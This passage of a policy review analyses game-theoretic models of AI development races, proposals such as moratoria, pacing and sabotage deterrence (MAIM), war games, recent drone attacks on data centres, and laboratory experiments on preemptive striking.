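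Unequal sharing can still help. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, transferring slightly more than 20 from the winner to the loser would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Verification and the last stage

Tan expects verification to have different effects early and late in the race. If inspectors can confirm that the rival will be unable to deploy for years, a developer can judge whether its system is safe enough without worrying about being overtaken. Near the end, inspectors may report that the rival is almost ready, and a developer that is slightly behind might then release an unsafe system at once. Tan's remedy is again to share the prize, so that developers are less afraid of coming second.

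Progress on safety makes it easier to set off a race in the last stage. In the simplified case, a side rushes only if it thinks the rival is more than 96 percent likely to deploy. If both sides' chance of success has risen to 80 percent, deploying is worth 80 − 100 − 5 = −25 and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −100, so a side rushes if it thinks the rival is more than 25 percent likely to deploy. Both sides would still prefer more research, since deploying has a negative value until the chance of success reaches 84 percent.

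The sprint is less likely if the laggard's system is less safe than the leader's, as it probably is. The risk of catastrophe then no longer cancels out when the laggard compares deploying with waiting. If the leader's chance of success is 20 percent and the laggard's is 10 percent, the laggard's expected payoff is −445 if it deploys and −400 if it waits. It would rush only if its own chance were above 17.5 percent. Tan's sprint would therefore happen only if the laggard's system were nearly as safe as the leader's, or the laggard believed it was.

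Abraham and colleagues put more emphasis on what inspection makes possible over time. In one version of their model, the race lasts many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the shared cost is 10, a country that accelerates first eventually incurs that cost, but it gains 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If we ignore the smaller profits earned before AGI, the country therefore holds back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a single round is below 50 percent. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice that the other side has sped up, so better inspection shortens each round, which lowers that chance and makes restraint easier to maintain. As AGI gets closer, inspectors have to work faster to achieve the same result.

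### A moratorium between two states

Roussel and colleagues examined whether two states might each choose to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically important mental work. A "pause" here means putting safety first, and a state that pauses may still build superintelligence before its rival does. In their model, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winning state raced, and none if it paused.

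This last assumption explains much of the difference from Tan. When two equal states compete and capability matters a great deal, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning. Pausing also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. The catastrophe therefore does not cancel out when the state compares pausing with racing, and if it would be bad enough, the state will pause even when it is certain its rival is racing.

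The table applies their formulas to two equal states. It measures the harm from catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, and "uncertainty" means doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence.

| Conditions | Mutual pause is stable if the cost is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
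| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. Uncertainty favours a pause because it makes speeding up less likely to decide who wins.

Suppose instead that one state is ahead, the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and the cost of catastrophe is 2. A mutual pause is stable as long as the leader's chance of winning a race is below 58 percent. Between 58 and 85 percent, the laggard races because it has too little hope of winning otherwise, and the leader races in response. Above 85 percent, the leader is confident enough to pause alone, but the laggard still races in the hope of overtaking it. An institution that reduces the leader's incentive to race may therefore have no effect on the laggard, which needs a better payoff from coming second.

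Roussel and colleagues warn that states are most tempted to sprint when they are nearly level. Lawfare argues instead that "the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a truce". The formulas partly support both views. Mutual racing is hardest to escape when the states are equal, because neither will stop alone unless the cost is above 8.9. But a mutual pause is also easiest to keep then, since neither state is far enough behind to have to gamble.

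The 15 percent figure comes from surveys in which researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from AI, but not how much a pause would lower that chance. If racing carried a risk of only 5 percent and brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters.

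### Firms that can slow down and speed up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm's top speed. Once the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, but not before, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

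Suppose two firms can each advance capability at a top speed of 1, while safety advances at 0.5. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If disasters occur at a constant rate below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and lasting restraint is impossible.

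If a firm's rival always races, slowing down would not slow the rival, so the firm would give up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate exceeds 1. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not, because slowing the leading system lowers the danger until the rival catches up.

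The two thresholds differ, leaving a range in which both outcomes are possible, only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds because firms have less to gain by outrunning it. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. These firms care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace themselves more readily.

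In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing without a regulator by threatening to race forever if either breaks the pattern. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, but AI companies often have internal models more advanced than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay before new capabilities become visible. In the example, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time when the disaster rate is 0.6, and about four times that when it is 0.8. Above a disaster rate of 1, they can sustain pacing with any delay. A rule requiring companies to disclose their internal models promptly would help most where the danger is moderate.

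This conclusion about secrecy seems to conflict with the 2016 model, in which knowing too much about a rival increased the danger. The teams in that model chose their level of care only once, so they could use information about a rival only to decide how much to cut back on safety. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to respond to a breach. The effect of transparency therefore depends partly on whether developers can still change course after learning what their rivals are doing.

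### Repetition, sabotage and what a state can know

Repeated play can undermine restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as two players who would grow fastest by cooperating but are driven to sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and weapons made possible by AGI, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could support caution, but in their model the countries could not damage each other's programmes. When one side can force its rival out of the race, a longer future can make victory more valuable, as it did for Garfinkel and Skaperdas's patient rivals. Root also finds that cooperation may become possible once the risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation build up.

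*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, separates the decision to build a weapon from the decision to use it, which people often treat as one. Building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that builds them alone can take from its rival, and if both build them, both have spent money on a standoff. Using them can be a stag hunt, in which each state does best if both hold back. Similarly, two states might be unable to stop each other from developing AGI but still able to agree not to deploy it until it was safe.

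*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, this is true if the shared danger is greater than the gain from being first and each state has good reason to expect restraint from the other. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, which would give each state a reason to expect restraint. If Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about inspecting AI are right, two states could both prefer restraint and still race because neither could show the other that it had slowed down.

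## Expert analyses and war games of attacks on a rival's AI programme

If two states cannot show each other that they have slowed their AI programmes, one may consider stopping the other by force. No state has openly attacked a rival to keep it from building AGI, so analysts reason from earlier preventive wars and nuclear strategy, or run war games in which people play officials in an invented crisis.

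### When leaders might attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), sets out variables that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive attack and applies them to three AGI scenarios. It finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military gains and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. In Powell's model, such gains enlarge the coming shift in power, and a lasting lead makes it permanent. A state that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to risk a war over a temporary disadvantage.

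*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and its earlier version both judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but consider a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual view that the lagging state attacks out of desperation. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a state that is behind would have to start a war over a project that might fail anyway. If the finding is right, institutions have to restrain the leading state as well as reassure the one that is behind.

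Nobody can check the "low" estimate against earlier AGI races, and the word covers a wide range. A risk of 1 percent a year sounds low but adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade. The estimate also depends on what leaders will come to believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 430* (2025) that officials who understand how powerful AI may become will be better prepared but may also be more inclined to attack. Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential. He adds that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that need to excite investors.

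In *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes wrote that in an extreme case the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, even before the system was finished. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

### Whether AGI would be decisive

James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to provide two of the decisive powers that enthusiasts attribute to it, attacks that nobody could defend against and immunity from nuclear attack. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, a state would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, in an operation of many thousands of steps that it could never rehearse in full. A plan with 1,000 independent steps would succeed about 90 percent of the time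 if each step worked 99.99 percent of the time, but only about 37 percent of the time if each worked 99.9 percent of the time. An AGI could not tell which reliability figure was right without a realistic test.

The threatened state can also adapt by adding decoys, cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, or delivering weapons by means other than missiles. Fearon accepts that these responses carry dangers of their own. To show how little wealth matters, he cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. On this view, even explosive economic growth would not let one nuclear power conquer another, so neither has much reason to attack the other's AI programme.

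Fearon's argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't rule out fighting over places that matter less to a nuclear power than its own survival. Fearon mentions that AGI could help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. Leaders also may not share his view. Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely, but he worries about mutual fear in a crisis. He proposes making retaliatory forces more robust, which he considers feasible.

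Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how close the other is. She therefore argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage in effect replies that speed makes developers cut corners. Rules that make progress visible would help if either of them is right. A pacing agreement would address Brundage's worry but could prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

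### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, put it forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from seeking dominance in this way. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first.

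MAIM discourages one kind of first strike, a dash for dominance, by threatening another, sabotage. Without shared rules, it is only a standing threat. It would become an institution if states agreed on what would trigger sabotage and how far each response could go. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend steps in this direction, including communicating escalation ladders clearly, building data centres far from cities, and being transparent about what happens inside them.

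Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer to critics, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), is that the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone recommends it. They argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so governments can only choose whether to make the resulting standoff more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage could be the default. It adds that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

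Both requirements are demanding, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, losing its project to sabotage at -20, and holding back at 0. It will hold back only if its rivals would stop the project more than 83 percent of the time. If they detect 90 percent of such projects and 90 percent of their attacks succeed, they stop 81 percent, and the state goes ahead. If the loss from sabotage were 100 instead of 20, rivals would need to stop the project only more than half the time, but sabotage that damaging would probably risk a war.

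Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack, while AI has nothing comparable. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, MAIM in its current form falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the two sides would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

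A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI programme may gain by striking even when the rival is probably not about to succeed. Suppose the state would lose 100 if the rival became dominant, sabotage works 90 percent of the time, and the expected loss from retaliation is 30. The state then gains by striking whenever it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is about to succeed. An escalation ladder would let the rival know what to expect, but it would not help the state judge whether an alarm was real. Explicit red lines also have drawbacks. Mueller points out that a rival can safely go right up to a line once it knows where the line is, and that leaders dislike committing themselves in advance.

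**Visibility.** Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, however, expects China to follow American projects closely, since American developers probably cannot keep their technical progress secret from Chinese intelligence. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China might therefore see American progress without feeling threatened, in which case it would not make the threat on which MAIM depends.

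**Dispersed and hardened computing.** Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely instead on less escalatory attacks, such as hacking and sabotage, which could spoil a training run without destroying every data centre. This approach fails if developers learn to keep hackers and saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM would then rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

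In the example above, suppose only missiles would work and using them raises the expected harm from retaliation from 30 to 80. The state now gains by striking only if it is at least 89 percent sure that the rival is about to succeed. It would act on fewer false alarms, but each strike would be far more dangerous. It might also wait too long, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably block the strike, as Mazarr notes.

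**Escalation.** If data centres were built far from cities, an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to general war. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of placing likely targets near civilians to make a state's threat to retaliate more believable. The two recommendations conflict because MAIM requires the consequences for a saboteur to be mild enough that states will carry out sabotage, whereas a state that wants to deter all attacks on its data centres should make those consequences as severe as it can.

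### Making an attack pointless

The main alternatives to MAIM would make AI programmes harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

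Suppose spare capacity and better security cut a saboteur's chance of success from 90 to 30 percent, while the harm from retaliation stays at 30. The saboteur then cannot gain by attacking, even if it is certain that its rival is about to succeed. The same measures would ruin MAIM, because a state bidding for dominance could expect to survive sabotage. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether an unchecked bid for dominance is more dangerous than a war started to prevent one. The Rideout strategy also reduces the danger from a rival's dominance, because a country that can counter the rival's new weapons has less to lose by coming second.

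Mazarr argues that peace lasted in the Cold War because neither superpower could profit from a first strike, whereas MAIM would require both rivals to keep a first strike available. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would support the promise with transparency, better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and a broad effort to protect society against AI-enabled attacks. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

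His case depends on AI advancing in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side total superiority. He also reports that neither government seems to expect such a moment. Stokes's discussion of preventive strikes shows that the idea gets some attention in Washington, at least outside government. The critics of MAIM are also a small group. Mueller and Mazarr wrote the 2025 critique with Rehman, and each has since written or co-written one of the alternatives, so the agreement among RAND's papers is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

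Mueller's own chapter gives reasons to doubt that protection would be enough. An attacker can choose the weakest point in a system that includes everything from power lines to individual researchers, so protecting most of it may achieve little. Some attacks also cost so close to nothing that they are worth trying even if they will probably fail. For example, a hack that costs 1 and has a 2 percent chance of gaining 100 is worth trying because its average gain is 2. The companies that own most American AI infrastructure may also resist paying for spare capacity they do not expect to need.

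Rewards for peaceful behaviour could fill part of the gap. Mueller suggests joint development or an exchange of technology, and thinks such rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. But rewards can conflict with a state's efforts to protect itself. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious and also better able to attack, and a state cannot both harden its data centres and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. The United States would find it hard to leave its data centres exposed in any case, because so much of its computing is redundant and privately owned.

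### A cartel to separate military from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe, who doubt that inspectors could monitor AI itself, propose a more limited goal. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special hardware or record their reasoning in a form inspectors could audit. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

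Their precedent is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed military missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Both countries later moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Neither country did this for arms control. The cartel would have to create a similar difference deliberately, in software that an engineer could change much faster than anyone could change a silo.

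Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers, and firms that stay out could lose markets. The American chemical industry, for example, faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it was left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In a footnote, they say the cartel can work only if being first to AGI does not give any state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries, blurring the line between military and civilian systems brings little lasting benefit, and the rules do not expose valuable company secrets. The first condition excludes the situation in which Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely. The cartel could reduce the everyday suspicion that leads states to arm, but its designers do not expect it to hold if leaders believe AGI will be decisive.

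### War games

War games have people make these decisions in a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI series and reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and receive a scenario that combines an acute crisis with a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them through its implications, staff present possible courses of action, and the group recommends one to the president. RAND used the same format for four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

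All the players in this format are on the American side. They can reveal which facts officials would ask for and which options officials would reject, but there is no opposing team to misread their moves or strike back. The format therefore cannot show whether fear on one side would increase fear on the other.

Other games do include rivals. In one long-running role-playing game, teams act as governments and technology firms competing over AI. Its organisers have found that cyberwarfare is generally widespread, mostly for espionage, and that cooperation is a major challenge. They have also found that teams often reach radically transformative AI at about the same time, so no team gains the lasting lead that would make an attack most tempting. That result may reflect the designers' assumptions about how technology spreads as much as the players' choices.

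War games are also limited by how few times they are run. If none of four runs ended in an attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, even if the game copied reality perfectly. According to a critical article on the defence site War on the Rocks, few games described as analytic measure statistical significance or include a control group. Players' backgrounds, the umpires and the structure of the game can all change the outcome. Defenders of the method reply, also in War on the Rocks, that games are valuable for showing how and why players decide, and that the discussion afterwards is essential because players explain their reasoning there. A game can thus uncover a route to war that nobody had thought of, but its designers cannot use it to estimate how likely that route is.

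### Attacks on data centres

Armies have begun to attack data centres, though not to stop AGI. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (Conflict and Environment Observatory, 2026) describes data centres as increasingly common targets in conflicts. The clearest cases come from two wars, both described in Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

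In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, but most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still copy.

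In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating cities. Within days Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Martin nevertheless expects almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia is perhaps three to five years behind the United States and China.

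These attacks show that drones can disable large, immobile buildings that are slow to rebuild. They also support the case for resilience, since only customers with copies of their data elsewhere recovered. Even the threat of attack can affect where companies build. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles, and the project is reportedly under review.

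The motives were different from those in the AGI scenarios. Iran and Ukraine were each already at war, and neither was trying to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which fits Mueller's view that limited attacks can fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. But Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other for years, so their restraint is weak evidence of how the United States or China would react to a missile attack in peacetime.

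The threat of retaliation did not protect Ukraine's data centres, since Russia struck them before Ukraine hit Yandex. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to attack data centres even in conflicts short of war as they learn how important these centres are. In peacetime, an attacker would have good reason to prefer sabotage that looks like an accident. The lack of any known attack on an AGI project is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

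## Laboratory experiments with people and with AI systems

When one country bombs another's data centre, outsiders can rarely tell how much it acted out of fear and how much out of greed or revenge. In an experiment, researchers can remove one of these motives and see whether people still attack. The participants are mostly students, so these studies are better evidence about what makes people more or less likely to strike than about how often governments would.

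### Striking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced the preemptive strike game in 2013. Two strangers sit in separate rooms with 1,500 yen each. For 60 seconds, either can press a button that costs 100 yen and destroys 1,000 yen of the other player's money. Whoever presses first also disables the other player's button. If neither presses, both keep their 1,500 yen.

Almost half of the players pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two players had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear, and only one player in 26 pressed it. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up study, concludes from these results that fear was the dominant motive and that spite had little to do with it. Greed could not have been the motive, because an attacker always ended up with less than if neither player had pressed. If the 1,000 yen had gone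 to the attacker, players might have attacked a disarmed opponent for the money.

The game is a stag hunt. If the other player waits, pressing earns 1,400 yen and waiting earns 1,500. If the other player presses, pressing earns 950 yen on average, assuming each has an even chance of being first, and waiting earns 500. Pressing therefore earns more on average if the chance that the other player will press is above 18 percent. Almost half of the players pressed, so the fear of attack was well founded. If the other player is equally likely to press or wait, pressing earns an average of 1,175 yen and waiting earns 1,000.

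*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) and the 2017 study used different payoffs. The break-even beliefs in the table depend on the same assumption about ties.

| Year | Yen after peace | Yen after striking first | Yen after being struck | Break-even belief | Players who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | Almost half |
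| 2016 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

The drop in strikes between the 2013 and 2017 experiments fits the theory, but the 2016 result does not. Players in 2016 had the least reason to strike, but they struck about twice as often as those in 2017. They also stood to lose 80 percent of their money if struck, compared with half in 2017, so people may react more to the size of the possible loss than to the odds at which striking becomes worthwhile. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the five minutes that the 2016 players had to think before the game began.

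The 2017 study sorted 176 Japanese students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The students struck members of their own group and of the other group at exactly the same rate. Thirty percent of men struck, compared with 5 percent of women. The overall rate in such an experiment therefore depends heavily on who takes part, and the rate among students may differ from the rate among cabinet members.

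Mifune and colleagues also had teams of three play. Teams facing a single person struck about twice as often as players in any other pairing. The researchers had expected people to strike most often when facing a team, because earlier research had found that groups frighten people more than individuals do. They suggest that the teams may have felt exposed, since a team stood to lose 1,200 yen in total and the single player only 400, or may have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would panic. An institution that reassured only the outnumbered side would have missed the side more likely to attack.

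Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, found similar behaviour in conflicts between groups. People attacked preemptively to protect their own group. When the experimenters removed the threat posed by the other group, there was full peace.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all earnings so far, most future income and the ability to strike back. The attacker gains nothing except safety. Even so, up to 80 percent of players struck in some conditions. Abbink and de Haan found no sign of pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it from each other. Trust could reduce hostility.

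### Weapons, secrecy and trade

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race to this game. They recruited 228 students at an Australian university. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50 and disabled the player with fewer rockets, even if that player had launched it. If both had the same number, it disabled both. A disabled player lost all lottery earnings so far and 90 percent of later ones. Players could also strike in a thirteenth round, after the last rockets had arrived.

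Striking never earned the attacker any money, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would buy no rockets and never strike.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
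| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the version with trade, the players could also divide AU$7 each round until one of them struck, which ended trade permanently. They had a minute to bring their demands to a total of AU$7 or less. An equal split gave each player AU$3.50, more than any lottery could pay. Nearly all the pairs that stayed at peace reached a deal every round, usually an equal one.

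This is a fairly direct test of the idea, central to the proposal for AI contract rights, that people will not attack a valuable trading partner. Trade reduced the share of pairs with a strike from 70 to 27 percent. With so few pairs, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 19 to 67 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. However, the conditions favoured peace, because the computer carried out every trade, so nobody could cheat, and an attacker could not seize the victim's money. Even so, more than a quarter of the pairs that could trade ended in a strike, and their players spent no less on rockets than those who could not trade.

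Hiding the rockets had a larger proportional effect. A player who cannot tell whether a strike will succeed has a good reason not to try. When players could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. When they could not, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, and no strike followed. The three strikes that occurred with hidden rockets were all between players with equal numbers, and one was a mistake.

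This complicates the case for verification, because an inspector who reports each side's exact strength also tells the stronger side when a strike will work. But these players had made no agreement for an inspector to check. Evidence that a rival has kept a promise not to build rockets might reassure a player where a count of the rockets does not, though the experiment did not test this.

The unequal games also seem to support Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that a large gap in strength can be safer than a small one. Of the 21 strikes without trade, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. However, nine strikes came in the first round, when half a rocket was the only gap possible. Pairs that got past that round without a strike had time for the gap to widen, so peace may have led to the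 wide gaps rather than resulted from them. With trade, eight of the 19 peaceful pairs stayed half a rocket apart in almost every round.

### Promises when power is shifting

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tests Fearon's model of preventive war. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes the offers. Only the declining player can start a war, so fear of being attacked plays no part. The winner of a war gets all 20 tokens, and the war costs each side 5 tokens. The declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage but only 0.3 in the second.

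War in the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can give at most 10 tokens in that stage and has no reason to give any in the second, when the declining player is too weak to profit from fighting. Players who maximize their expected tokens would therefore always go to war. The experimenters changed one rule at a time and tested the game with 470 students in Nanjing, who each played 20 rounds.

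| Rule | Wars predicted | Early wars observed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Always | 57% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning cut from 0.8 to 0.7 | Never | 41% |
| Rising player's promise about the second stage is binding | Never | 44% |
| Two minutes of free chat before each round | Always | 29% |
| Same two players meet in every round | Always | 37% |
| Cost of war raised from 5 tokens to 9 | Never | 27% |
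| Cost of war cut from 5 tokens to 1 | Always | 72% |

Every change moved the war rate in the hoped-for direction, but none came close to producing the complete switch between war and peace in the model. Binding promises, the remedy that Fearon's argument suggests most directly, cut wars by only 12 percentage points. One reason is that many rising players promised too little. In 42 percent of cases, their two offers added up to less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from war, and 60 percent of those offers led to war. But 32 percent of adequate offers also led to war, although accepting them was on average at least as good for the declining player as fighting and carried no risk.

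The rising players did not earn more when they could bind themselves. They averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 3.7 in the basic game, while the declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. If the same were true of states, a rising state might see little point in setting up the institution, even though it would make war less likely.

Chat had a larger effect than binding promises, though nothing the players said was enforceable. Players tended to settle on one of two equal divisions, 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The 5-and-5 division requires trust, because the rising player can refuse to pay the last 5. Without chat, an opening offer of 5 led to war 66 percent of the time, and with chat this fell to 31 percent. Rising players earned 6.4 tokens on average and declining players lost nothing.

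Apparently the conversation helped, rather than the promise. In the basic game the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage, and Abbink and colleagues found that these announcements did not affect the decision to fight. They cite a 2013 experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta with a similar result, in which players could make side payments to avoid a conflict, but the payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. But a 2015 experiment by Kimbrough and others found that an agreement to settle by coin flip could reduce conflict even though the loser was free to fight anyway. That is a little encouraging for Powell's lottery, whose weakness was that nobody could make the loser accept the result.

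Raising the cost of war to 9 tokens worked best overall. For the declining player, this is the same as a penalty of 4 tokens for attacking, which cuts the value of war from 11 to 7. An offer of 7 should then have been enough, but the players still fought over many offers below 10. When the rising player offered all 10, only 8 percent fought. Wars almost disappeared in the later rounds, once rising players had learned to offer the full amount. So the penalty prevented war mainly when combined with terms the other side thought were fair.

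Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a longer future makes fighting less likely. Pairs who met repeatedly fought 37 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for strangers. But a 2011 experiment by Tingley, described by Abbink and colleagues, found more preventive wars when the discount factor was higher (that is, when future payoffs counted for more), as several of the models predict.

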